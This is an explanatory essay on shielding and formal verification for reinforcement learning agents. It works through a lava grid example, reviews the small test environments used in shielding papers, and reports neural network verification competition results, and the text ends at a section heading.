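# The scale gap between formal methods benchmarks and deployed AI agents

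## What do formal methods prove about an agent, and what makes a problem large?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system obeys a stated rule. Engineers have long used them on computer chips and communication protocols. More recently, researchers have applied them to agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe a situation and choose an action. Most of the agents in this research live in grid worlds, arcade games or small control problems. The agents that companies now deploy are mostly LLM agents, large language models that work on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading the results. Because of how these proofs work, a proof about an agent in a grid world does not carry over to an agent with a command line.

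### A grid with lava

Here is an invented grid of sixteen squares.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | start | ice | dry | exit |
| **3** | dry | dry | dry | dry |
| **2** | dry | ice | ice | lava |
| **1** | dry | dry | dry | dry |

The agent can move north, south, east or west. On dry ground the move always works, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is. On ice the chosen move happens nine times in ten, and one time in ten the agent slides one square east regardless of the move it chose.

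A state is one complete situation of the agent and its environment. In this grid, the agent's square alone determines the state, so the state space, the set of all possible states, has sixteen members. States, actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and action make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in this field. Researchers usually train the agent by reinforcement learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop: the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and over many episodes the agent learns a policy, a way of choosing actions that serves its objective. Nothing in this loop prevents the agent from entering the lava during training.

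The specification formally states the rule the agent must follow. Here it is one line, G ¬lava, which means "at every step, not lava". It is written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. Linear temporal logic, a common version, adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (one thing holds until another does).

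G ¬lava is a safety property, which informally means that something bad never happens. More exactly, every run that violates a safety property does so within finitely many steps, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. F exit, "the agent eventually reaches the exit", is not a safety property, because after any finite number of steps the agent might still reach the exit. An agent that spends forever bumping against the wall in a corner satisfies G ¬lava, so a proof of safety is not evidence that the agent is useful.

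Some rules depend on the past, such as a rule that the agent must not use the exit before picking up a key. The agent's square alone then doesn't determine whether a step onto d4 breaks the rule. The usual remedy is to build a small automaton that tracks just enough history (key or no key) and pair its states with the squares. The rule then becomes a matter of avoiding certain states again, but the model is about twice as large. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) sets out this construction step by step.

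### From model checking to a shield

Model checking computes, for every state of a model, whether a specification holds or with what probability. For "never enter lava, however bad the luck", the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Goodall and colleagues' version deletes the bad states, then repeatedly deletes any state where every available action might lead to a deleted state, until there are none left to delete.

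We therefore delete the lava square, d2. Every action on c2 has a one-in-ten chance of sliding the agent into d2, so we delete c2 as well. On the next pass we delete b2, because every action there may end on c2. The pass after that deletes nothing. An agent on a2 could walk onto b2 but has other moves, so a2 stays. The ice on b4 also stays, since a slide from there ends on dry ground. Thirteen squares remain, and from each of them the agent has at least one action that is certain to keep it among the thirteen.

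The calculation rules out b2 and c2 because safety there depends on luck, even though neither is lava and an agent might well cross both unharmed. A simple runtime monitor, by contrast, is a program that checks each action against a rule as the agent runs. If it stopped only moves aimed at lava, it would let the agent move onto b2. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything abnormal has happened. The paper also works through the example of a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds. The calculation forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, although that number appears nowhere in the rule.

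A shield is a component, computed from the model, that permits an action only if every possible outcome lies in the surviving set. In the grid it blocks 7 of the 52 combinations of surviving square and action: the move east from a2, and the moves from rows 1 and 3 into b2, c2 and d2. With the shield, the agent never enters lava, whatever its policy, so the agent may be a neural network that nobody understands. The proof covers the network and shield together and does not establish that the network itself has learned anything about lava. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove what they call minimum interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation.

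A shield can act before or after the agent chooses a move. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe moves to choose from, which on a2 are north, south and west. This works only if the agent can take a restricted list as input. A post-posed shield checks the move the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. It works with any agent, including one whose training has ended, but someone must decide what the replacement will be. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) suggests a fixed harmless action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. It also warns that corrections during training can bias what the agent learns.

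### When some risk is unavoidable

Absolute safety is often too much to ask for. If every square were icy and a slide could go in any direction, the procedure above would delete the whole grid. Probabilistic model checking therefore computes how likely disaster is. Write v(s) for the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching lava from state s. Lava itself has v = 1, and everywhere else

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′), and v(s) = the smallest risk(s, a) over the available actions.

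The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The best move on c2 is north or south, with a risk of 0.1. On b2 the agent dies only if it slides to c2 and then slides again, so v(b2) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A computer usually finds these values by setting every non-lava state to zero and applying the equations repeatedly. After the first round, c2 is at 0.1 and b2 is still at zero. After the second, b2 is at 0.01. Stopping early therefore understates the risk, so rigorous tools also compute an upper bound and stop only when the upper and lower bounds are close.

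A shield now needs a rule for how much risk to let through. Pranger and Könighofer use a fixed threshold, and fall back on the least risky actions when none meets it. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the best one available. Their δ-shield, with δ between 0 and 1, follows this rule:

keep action a if δ × risk(a) ≤ the lowest available risk.

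Suppose three moves carry risks of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, and δ = 0.4. The lowest available risk is 0.02.

| Risk of the move | δ × risk | At most 0.02? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.008 | yes | keep |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | yes, exactly | keep |
| 0.30 | 0.120 | no | block |

With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest action, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. Because the shield compares each action's risk with that of the safest action, it always leaves the agent a move, even when every move is dangerous. The same comparison makes the shield strict when some moves carry no risk. On a2, the move onto the ice has a risk of only 0.01, but any positive δ blocks it because the other moves have none.

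A δ-shield does not guarantee any particular overall level of safety. Because v is defined in terms of what is "achievable", each risk figure assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible from the next step on, but the shield does not make it do so. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a run of bad choices can still end in a violation with high probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the safest behaviour reaches the bad state with probability 0.1 and the most reckless with probability 0.271. One of the risky moves has a risk of 0.19 if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Multiplying that by δ = 0.4 gives 0.076, which is below 0.1, so the shield allows the move, and it allows the next one by the same calculation.

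Better engineering can only partly repair this. Heck and colleagues prove that for allowed risks strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave every safe agent alone. Their proof uses a model with five states. A coin flip sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the allowed risk is 0.5. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one room has a 0.5 risk of dying, which is within the limit, while an agent that would take it in both is certain to die. When an agent chooses the fatal action in one room, the shield has no way to distinguish between these two cases, because the difference depends on what the agent would have done in the other room. When the allowed risk is zero, the conflict disappears and the classical shield does both. For other risks, Heck and colleagues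 build shields that keep the safety guarantee but block some safe agents.

### How sixteen states become sixteen million

The grid has only sixteen squares, but small additions quickly multiply the number of states. With one moving adversary, a state must record two positions, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 states. A second adversary raises that to 4,096. If each of the twelve dry squares also holds a coin, each coin doubles the count because it can be either present or gone, and the total becomes 2¹² × 4,096 = 16,777,216.

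The state space of a system of components running side by side is the product of the components' state spaces, so it grows exponentially with the number of components (*Model checking*, 2019). This is known as the state explosion problem. Tripakis (2019), in *State explosion*, calls it the number one problem in formal verification, still unsolved but far more manageable than forty years earlier. Ten on/off memory elements have 1,024 possible states, which are easy to check. By his count, the innermost cache of one ordinary processor core has 2 to the power of 512,000 possible states, a number with more than 150,000 digits.

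The number of states explodes the same way in games. Jansen and colleagues estimate that one level of the arcade game Pac-Man has about 10⁵⁰ states, mostly because of the dots that the player collects. Coins and dots don't affect whether the agent dies, so a safety model can leave them out, which reduced the level to about 10¹² states.

### Five senses of "large"

A problem can be too large for formal methods in several ways, and state counts capture one of them.

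- The number of states governs memory and computing time. Pranger and Könighofer's tool, for instance, lists states one by one, which confines it to small state spaces.
- The horizon is the number of future steps that an analysis or guarantee covers. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rule that the agent must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps. Short horizons are cheaper, and long ones can be uninformative: with an unavoidable risk of 1% per step, the chance of disaster is about 10% over 10 steps and over 99% over 500. Errors in the model pile up with the horizon as well.
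- The range of actions matters because a shield of the kind above needs a risk figure for every action in every state. The grid has four moves per square. An agent that types commands can type nearly anything.
- Someone has to have a model of the environment. The designer of a grid world has one already, since the rules of the game are the model, and Pranger and Könighofer's software can translate their grids automatically. Outside such settings they regard writing the model as the main remaining obstacle. Nobody has a transition table for an office's email system and the people who write to it.
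- The rule may be hard to write down. As *Model checking* notes, a checker can verify only requirements that someone has stated and formalised. "Never enter lava" picks out one square. "Never send confidential material to an outsider" needs a definition of "confidential" that a program can apply to any message.

A problem can be large in some of these senses but not others. Pac-Man has an enormous state space but only a handful of moves and a rule that fits on one line. An assistant that answers email could be hard in the last two senses even if it handled three messages a day. Faster computers and better algorithms mostly help with the first two senses. They do little for a missing model or a rule that nobody can formalise, so a state count alone is a poor measure of how far a method is from working on deployed agents.

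### Proof, PAC guarantee, test result

Safety claims also differ in what supports them. A sound method never declares a system safe when its model violates the specification. The deletion procedure for the grid is sound, so if it keeps a square, then in the model the agent can avoid lava from there with certainty. This guarantee covers only the model, so if a2, which the model treats as dry, is really icy, the agent can slide from there across b2 and c2 into the lava, even though the proof about the model is still correct. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into the mathematics by ending the shield's obligation as soon as the environment does something the model excludes. Pessimistic assumptions in the model can make up for some ignorance. For example, if the model treats the adversary's moves as the worst possible ones, the guarantee holds against any adversary whose moves the model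 allows.

Often nobody knows the probabilities, so someone has to estimate them. Suppose a designer watches twenty moves on the ice. If the true slide rate is one in ten, there is a 12% chance of seeing no slides, and a shield built on the observed rate of zero would then let the agent move onto c2. A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") attaches a margin of error and a confidence level to the estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent samples, estimating the slide rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 observed moves, and to within 0.01 takes 18,445. Those counts are for one probability, and a model may contain millions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields from such estimates by planning for every probability within the margin of error. In its experiments, these shields kept to the required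 safety level but were too cautious when samples were few. Shields built on best estimates alone did not keep to that level.

A test result is the weakest of the three. The agent ran a thousand times and never touched the lava. If the runs were independent and resembled later use, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which is a modest statistical guarantee. The runs no longer support that bound if someone retrains the agent, moves the ice or lets an adversary pick the starting square. A shield's proof would still hold after retraining, or if an adversary picked the starting square from the thirteen safe ones, because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. Moving the ice would invalidate the proof too, until someone updated the model.

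## Which environments do shielding papers test on?

Five shielding papers tested mostly on grids not much larger than the one with lava. Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in the earliest, a 2018 conference paper. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) added agents that cannot see their whole situation. The other three, all from 2026, are *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and a software paper by Pranger and Könighofer.

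These five papers were hand-picked, without a systematic search. The sample has no papers from between Carr and colleagues' paper and 2026, and Bettina Könighofer co-wrote three of the five. It leaves out Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man and warehouse experiments, as well as the shields for continuous systems and for teams of agents that Pranger and Könighofer list as related work. The table therefore gives a fair idea of what an experiment looks like, but not of how common each kind is.

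Numbers marked "derived" are calculated from the environment's description, and those with a ≤ sign are upper bounds. The papers report the rest. ∞ means the rule has no time limit.

| Paper | Environment | States | Actions | Horizon | Model | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | 9×9 grid with bombs | ≤ 243 (derived) | 4 | ∞ | given | no crashes; at most two steps in a row on a bomb |
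| | 15×9 grid with an opponent | ≤ 18,225 (derived) | 4 | ∞ | given | no crash into a wall or the opponent |
| | Simulated car | continuous | 8 headings | ∞ | given | no crash into a wall |
| | Seaquest (Atari) | not reported | not reported | ∞ | given | surface before the oxygen runs out; no needless surfacing |
| | Water tank | 602 | 2 | ∞ | given | never empty or overflowing; three seconds between valve changes |
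| Carr and colleagues | Obstacle | 37 | 4 | ∞ | given, without probabilities | avoid traps, reach the exit |
| | Refuel | 270 | moves, recharge | ∞ | same | avoid an obstacle and an empty battery, reach the far corner |
| | Rocks | 331 | moves, test a rock | ∞ | same | collect no dangerous rock, deliver a good one |
| | Evade | 4,232 | moves, scan | ∞ | same | avoid a faster robot, reach the door |
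| | Intercept | 4,705 | moves | ∞ | same | catch a robot before it escapes |
| | Avoid | 5,976 | moves | ∞ | same | keep away from patrols, reach the far corner |
| *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Media buffer | 1,040 | 2 | 100 steps | probabilities learned | at most 50 uses of the fast mode |
| | Media buffer with a danger level | 44,440, cut to 2,222 | 2 | 100 steps | same | danger level never above 20 |
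| | 15×15 bomb grid | 225 | 5 | ∞ | same | never step on a bomb |
| | Same grid, longer rule | 4,950 | 5 | ∞ | same | after a bomb, two steps in a row with a medic, starting within ten steps |
| | Pac-Man, normal and slippery | 4,624 without the coins | not reported | ∞ | same | never meet the ghost |
| *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Frozen Lake, 5×5 to 50×50 | 25 to 2,500 (derived) | 4 | ∞ | given | never fall into a hole |
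| | Highway, four versions | 358 to 232,216 table entries | 3 or 5 | ∞ | given | stay 20 metres from other cars |
| | Aircraft taxiing, two versions | 1,105 and 1,107 table entries | 3 | ∞ | given | stay near the centreline and roughly straight |
| Pranger and Könighofer | Slippery cliff | not reported | moves | ∞ | generated from the grid | never enter lava |
| | Patrolling adversary | not reported | moves | ∞ | same | never get caught |

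Fourteen of the 21 entries are grids, counting Pac-Man's maze. No paper that gives the number of actions reports more than eight. The unlimited horizons take little computation in a finite model. On the lava grid, for example, the deletion procedure stopped after a few passes, and the squares it kept are safe forever.

### How much of the environment a shield represents

In Alshiekh and colleagues' two grids, the shield's model was exact. The smaller grid has at most 81 squares, and a counter for consecutive steps on a bomb can take three values, so there are at most 243 states. The upper bound for the larger grid is the number of ways to pair a square with a position of the opponent. The true number of states is far lower because the opponent only circles the centre. Computing the shields took 2 seconds for the smaller grid and 0.6 seconds for the larger.

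The agents in these grids had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. Only unshielded agents were penalised for crashing, and shielded agents tended to learn faster. Part of the speed came from letting the agent rank up to three moves. The shield carries out the first safe move, and the agent can learn from both that move and each rejected one. On the larger grid, only an agent that ranked three moves and received no penalty for rejected moves found the best route.

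The water tank's 602 states match 100 water levels times six valve histories, plus two special end states. The model omits the heater's energy use, which the agent was learning to reduce but which doesn't affect safety.

The difference between the model and the environment is clearest with the car. It drives around a block in a square of 480 by 480 pixels, moving 3 pixels and turning at most 7.5 degrees per step. Even with positions rounded to whole pixels and headings to multiples of 7.5 degrees, there are about 11 million combinations of position and heading. The shield's only input is which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. If that means one yes-or-no value for each of four sides, there are at most 16 possible inputs. That was enough to keep the shielded car from ever crashing, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

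In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, picks up divers, avoids or destroys other objects, and has to surface for air. An Atari console has 128 bytes of working memory, which can be in 2¹⁰²⁴ different states. The shield used the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. With the shield, the agent never ran out of oxygen, never surfaced early without a diver, and scored about as well as it did without the shield. But neither the rules nor the shield's listed inputs include enemies, so the submarine can collide with one without violating the guarantee. The agent had to learn from the screen image, but the shield took its inputs directly from the game simulator, so it didn't need a reliable way to read the oxygen gauge from pixels.

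In 2018, shielding worked on a small oxygen problem inside an Atari game, so it would be misleading to say that it "worked on Atari." The result is still useful because it shows that the part of a complicated environment that matters for a given rule can be tiny.

### When the agent cannot see its own state

All the shields above need to know the current state, or at least its safety-relevant part. Carr and colleagues drop this requirement. Their environments are partially observable, meaning the agent gets only a limited or noisy observation and several states may fit what it has observed so far. Their shield tracks all the states that are still possible.

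Suppose the agent on the lava grid knows only that it is on a2 or a3. Moving east is safe from a3 but leads onto b2 from a2, so the shield has to block it. The shield also has to check the possible states together rather than one by one. If north is the only safe move from one state and south is the only safe move from another, an agent that cannot tell them apart has no safe move, even though each state has one.

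The shield therefore has to classify sets of states, and there are many more sets than states. Sixteen squares have 65,535 non-empty subsets. The 37 states of Obstacle, the smallest of Carr and colleagues' grids, have about 137 billion, and for the 5,976 states of Avoid, the number of subsets has 1,799 digits. Most of these sets never occur, because every observation rules out some states. Still, finding a safe policy in such a model is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm's computing time grows exponentially with the size of the model in the worst case.

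In practice, the shields took between 2 seconds (Obstacle) and 167 seconds (Avoid) to compute with a method based on a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports about 15 seconds on a laptop for a fully visible frozen lake with 2,500 squares. The tools, rules and machines differ, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the extra computation time.

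One advantage of tracking sets is that the model doesn't need probabilities, only a list of which transitions can happen. If a rule only requires the agent to avoid something, the list can include transitions that never occur, and the shield will just be more cautious than necessary. Carr and colleagues' rules also require the agent to reach a goal, and for these the list has to be exactly right. Even then, the shield only keeps the agent out of dead ends. The proof that the agent eventually reaches the goal assumes that the agent keeps trying every allowed action, and it puts no limit on how long this takes.

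The experiments compared agents over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six grids.

| Training | Episodes with a violation, during learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

An agent can evidently learn to follow most of the shield's restrictions on its own if the shield is phased out slowly. But five violations still occurred, and no theorem covers an agent once its shield is removed.

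Shielding did not always help with the task. In Evade, an agent choosing at random reached the door only about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. In Refuel, unshielded agents did better when episodes were very short, because they risked running out of fuel and often did not run out.

### Three designs from 2026

Pranger and Könighofer mainly address the work of setting up a shield. Users of their earlier tool, Tempest, had to write a model in a specialised language, run the tool from the command line and parse the resulting lookup table themselves. With their new library, TempestPy, users can generate the model, compute the shield and wrap it around the environment in an ordinary Python training script. The models come from MiniGridSafe, which extends a popular collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat by accident, and other moving agents.

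The experiments use two grids, with five training runs per setting. In the first, the agent walks along a slippery cliff above lava, and the shield allows a risk of 1% or 0.1% per action. Both versions earned high rewards early in training with only a few falls. The unshielded agent also earned a reasonable reward by the end, but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second grid, an adversary patrols a fixed route. The shield's model leaves out the route and has the adversary always make the worst possible move. With no risk allowed, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture effectively.

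The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits the agent's total risk instead of using a fixed threshold for each action. The agent starts with a budget, which is the total probability of breaking the rule that the designer will accept. This is 5% in normal Pac-Man and 50% in the slippery version. With every move, the agent divides its remaining budget among the possible next states. The shield allows the move only if the expected share is no more than the current budget, even under the worst probabilities within the margin of error of the shield's estimates.

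The paper proves that this shield admits only safe policies and, under certain conditions, admits arbitrarily close approximations of every safe policy. Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can do both, but this one avoids that limit by requiring the agent to commit itself in advance. In the example with the two rooms, the agent must decide before the coin flip which room gets the budget, information that an ordinary shield lacks. For simplicity, the software spreads any spare budget evenly over the next states, which removes some of the agent's freedom. Each room would then get 0.5, and an agent that meant to take the fatal action in only one room could no longer do so.

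When the transition probabilities are unknown, estimating them takes a lot of data. The experiments drew up to 20,000 samples from a simulator for each pair of state and action. The bomb grid has 225 squares and 5 actions, which makes 1,125 pairs, so sampling at that rate takes 22.5 million simulated moves. In slippery Pac-Man, small samples left the margins of error so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more data, rewards came close to those of a shield built from the true probabilities. Sampling also cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer has to know in advance which transitions exist, or assume a minimum probability for any that do.

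Each evaluation in these experiments consisted of 15 episodes. That is a small sample for checking the medic rule, which must hold 99% of the time. An agent that broke the rule in one episode out of ten would still complete all 15 without a violation about 21% of the time. The evidence for that rule therefore comes much more from the proof than from the test.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses a different problem, which is that nobody can read a shield. In its highway example, the shield's lookup table has 358 entries with two lanes and a fixed speed. Adding a third lane and a variable speed increases the table to 232,216 entries and the time to compute the shield from 0.1 to 50 seconds. The method first sorts states into four groups by risk and describes the groups with a decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions such as "is the nearest car less than 10 metres away?".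 A second tree explains which actions the shield allows in the current situation, and a third shows how a blocked action could lead to a violation.

The trees are far smaller than the tables. Even a single tree for the largest highway has only 555 nodes, and the split version needs a few dozen per tree. The trees are this small partly because people supplied helpful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hole. The paper measures how understandable an explanation is by its number of nodes and leaves a study with actual users to future work.

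### What has changed since 2018

Shields have become much easier to use, at least for grids, and can now handle hidden states and probabilities that aren't known exactly. In 2018 the opponent circled the grid on a route that the model reproduced exactly, but Pranger and Könighofer's tool now has sound algorithms for opponents that can do anything the model allows.

The environments have changed much less. The largest state count that Carr and colleagues report is 5,976, and the largest model from which *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* computes a shield has 4,950 states. That model represents a bomb grid, for which the paper cites Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments as a precedent. In May 2026, Goodall and colleagues taught a tutorial on shielding at AAMAS, a leading conference on autonomous agents. Their running example was a miniature Pac-Man with one ghost, food to collect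 and five actions, and their demonstrations included a bomb grid and a Pac-Man with coins. The research papers use nearly the same examples. The tutorial alone would be weak evidence about the field, because teachers have good reasons to choose small examples.

Pranger and Könighofer plan to switch from listing individual states to symbolic model checking, which uses formulas to describe whole sets of states. They also want to generate models automatically for a robotics simulator.

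### Are toy environments a fair test?

One good reason to use a small grid is that the true probabilities can be known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* could therefore compare its shield with one built from those probabilities and measure how much reward was lost to uncertainty about them. This comparison is impossible in environments where the true probabilities are unknown.

Small environments also need little computing power. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* generated 100 random frozen lakes for its main scaling experiment, ten at each of ten sizes, and computed all the shields on a laptop. Researchers can also change one thing at a time in a small environment. When the paper repeated its experiment with fewer and with more holes, the trees stayed small in lakes where holes covered about 4% of the squares and grew when they covered 20%. When Carr and colleagues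 let their agents see everything in the same six grids, the agents quickly learned the best policy in all of them, even without a shield, which showed that the limited view had made the grids hard.

These environments come with everything a shield needs, which is a stronger objection to them than their size. In MiniGridSafe, the program that defines the grid also generates the model, so the two agree by construction. This is convenient for anyone learning to use shields, but it means that no experiment there can expose a modelling mistake. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because there is no way to know which actions are unsafe without one.

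The highway experiments show what modelling involves when someone else has written the environment. In the highway simulator, a car's speed after a lane change can depend on what the driver did one step earlier. For the most complex version, the modellers had to notice this and add the previous action to the state. That simulator was public, and they could run it as often as they liked, but the taxiing simulator was closed-source, so they could not train an agent in it. They computed a shield from their own model of the aircraft and report no test of whether a shielded agent stays safe in the simulator.

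The rules and actions are also easy to handle. The most complicated rule in the table, the one about the medic, needs an automaton with 22 states, which makes the model of the bomb grid 22 times as large. With only five actions, the shield then needs 24,750 risk values, a manageable number.

Small environments are a fair test of the algorithms that compute a shield from a model, since a mistake in them would probably show up on a 4×4 grid. They barely test how well someone can write the model and the rule in the first place. Good results on grids should therefore greatly raise confidence in the algorithms, but only slightly raise confidence that shields will work in settings no one has modelled. It would be more informative to have one group write the model and another supply an environment whose code the first group cannot read, and then count how often the shielded agent breaks the rule.

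## How large are the neural networks that verifiers can handle?

Neural network verification analyzes a network's weights directly, whereas a shield only filters the network's actions. The user specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and the verifier tries to determine whether every input in the region produces an output that meets the condition. The most common condition is local robustness, which for an image classifier means that the label of a given photo stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region that violates the condition, but it often runs out of time before finding either.

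### A network small enough to check by hand

Take an invented network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = h₁ − h₂.

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

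The simplest method calculates an interval for each neuron, layer by layer. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₁. The input to the second neuron lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output is then at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. The true maximum is 1. The method overestimates it because h₁ can only reach 2 when h₂ reaches 1, and separate intervals don't capture that dependence.

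Branch and bound splits the region into pieces and checks each one separately. Where x₁ is at most 0.5, the sum is at most 1.5, so the output is also at most 1.5, and that half of the region is verified. The same argument covers the quarter where x₁ is at least 0.5 and x₂ is at most 0.5. The remaining quarter has to be cut into four smaller squares, and the interval calculation gives a maximum of exactly 1.5 on each. The full proof uses six boxes. If the limit had been 0.9, the search could have stopped at the counterexample x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, where the output is 1.

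Splitting the input region is impractical for images, since halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values once gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. A verifier can instead split on whether a neuron is on or off, and here splitting on h₂ gives a proof with two cases. If h₂ is off, the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 1. If h₂ is on, the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1. Only a neuron whose input can be either negative or positive within the region needs such a split, so h₁ never does. But n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so verifiers are designed to avoid splitting where possible.

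They do this by linear bound propagation, which carries linear formulas through the network instead of plain intervals. ReLU(t) is never less than t, so h₂ is at least x₁ + x₂ − 1. Since h₁ = x₁ + x₂, the output h₁ − h₂ is at most 1, and no splitting is needed to show it. The strongest current tools run linear bound propagation on graphics processors and use branch and bound where the linear bounds are too loose.

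### From 13,000 parameters to 138 million

The main contest for these tools is VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, with the entrants' votes deciding which benchmark went into which track. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer cost 150. The winner was α,β-CROWN, a tool built on linear bound propagation. These are its results on eight of the benchmarks:

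| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 15 | 17 | 100% |
| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 100% |
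| CIFAR-100 (photo classifiers) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet (photo classifier) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| VGGNet16 (photo classifier) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |

"Solved" means that the tool reached an answer, which may be a counterexample showing that the network fails. A quarter of the answers on ACAS Xu were counterexamples. This benchmark has 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which advise a pilot whether and how to turn. One property requires that the network not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some checks took days and some never finished. Several tools now complete nearly all of them within the time limit of about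 two minutes each.

Of the networks in the table, the two vision transformers are the most closely related to language models. A transformer cuts its input into pieces and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each piece influences the others. The α,β-CROWN team acknowledges that it made these two shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. One has two layers and the other three, each with three attention heads. They classify images of 32 by 32 pixels, cut into 4 or 16 patches, with about 60% accuracy.

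The team also replaced layer normalization, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalization. Layer normalization divides by a quantity computed from the current input, so the divisor varies across the region. Batch normalization in a trained network uses fixed numbers, which avoids this difficulty.

Each question allows every pixel value to change by at most 1/255, one brightness step. The team discarded images for which an attack had already found a counterexample and those that a basic method could easily verify. The 62.5% therefore covers only the harder images that remained, and the rate on randomly chosen images could be quite different.

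### Why the parameter count misleads

VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, but it need not be 1,800 times as hard to verify. In the invented network, if x₂ is fixed at 0 and only x₁ varies, the second neuron's input lies between −1 and 0. h₂ is then always zero, and plain intervals give the exact range of 0 to 1 without any splitting. The weights are unchanged, but the smaller input range leaves no neuron undecided.

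When only a few of a large network's inputs vary, or when they vary very little, most neurons stay on one side of zero. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, and a chain of linear functions is easy to bound however many weights it contains. Some VGGNet16 questions change a single pixel, though others change all 150,528 input values. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

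The tool ReluSplitter provides more direct evidence. It rewrites a network so that more neurons are undecided but every input still gives the same output, and the property is then harder to verify.

The comparison in the table is not entirely fair to the transformers, however. The rules allowed six hours per benchmark, so the 18 VGGNet16 questions could take up to 20 minutes each on average, while the transformer questions had 100 seconds each. Eighteen questions is also a very small sample. Still, VGGNet16's perfect score shows that size alone doesn't prevent verifiers from handling a network.

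Training a network to keep its bounds tight also makes it easier to verify, but usually less accurate. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen contributed six image classifiers trained in this way. The most accurate of them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, labels 85.4% of test images correctly, while ordinary classifiers have long exceeded 95%. α,β-CROWN could prove that Kaulen's classifier stays correct under changes of 2/255 for 60.3% of test images. Of 60,000 questions about the six networks, 2,994 remained unanswered after 1,000 seconds each.

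### What changed in 2026, and how far to trust the answers

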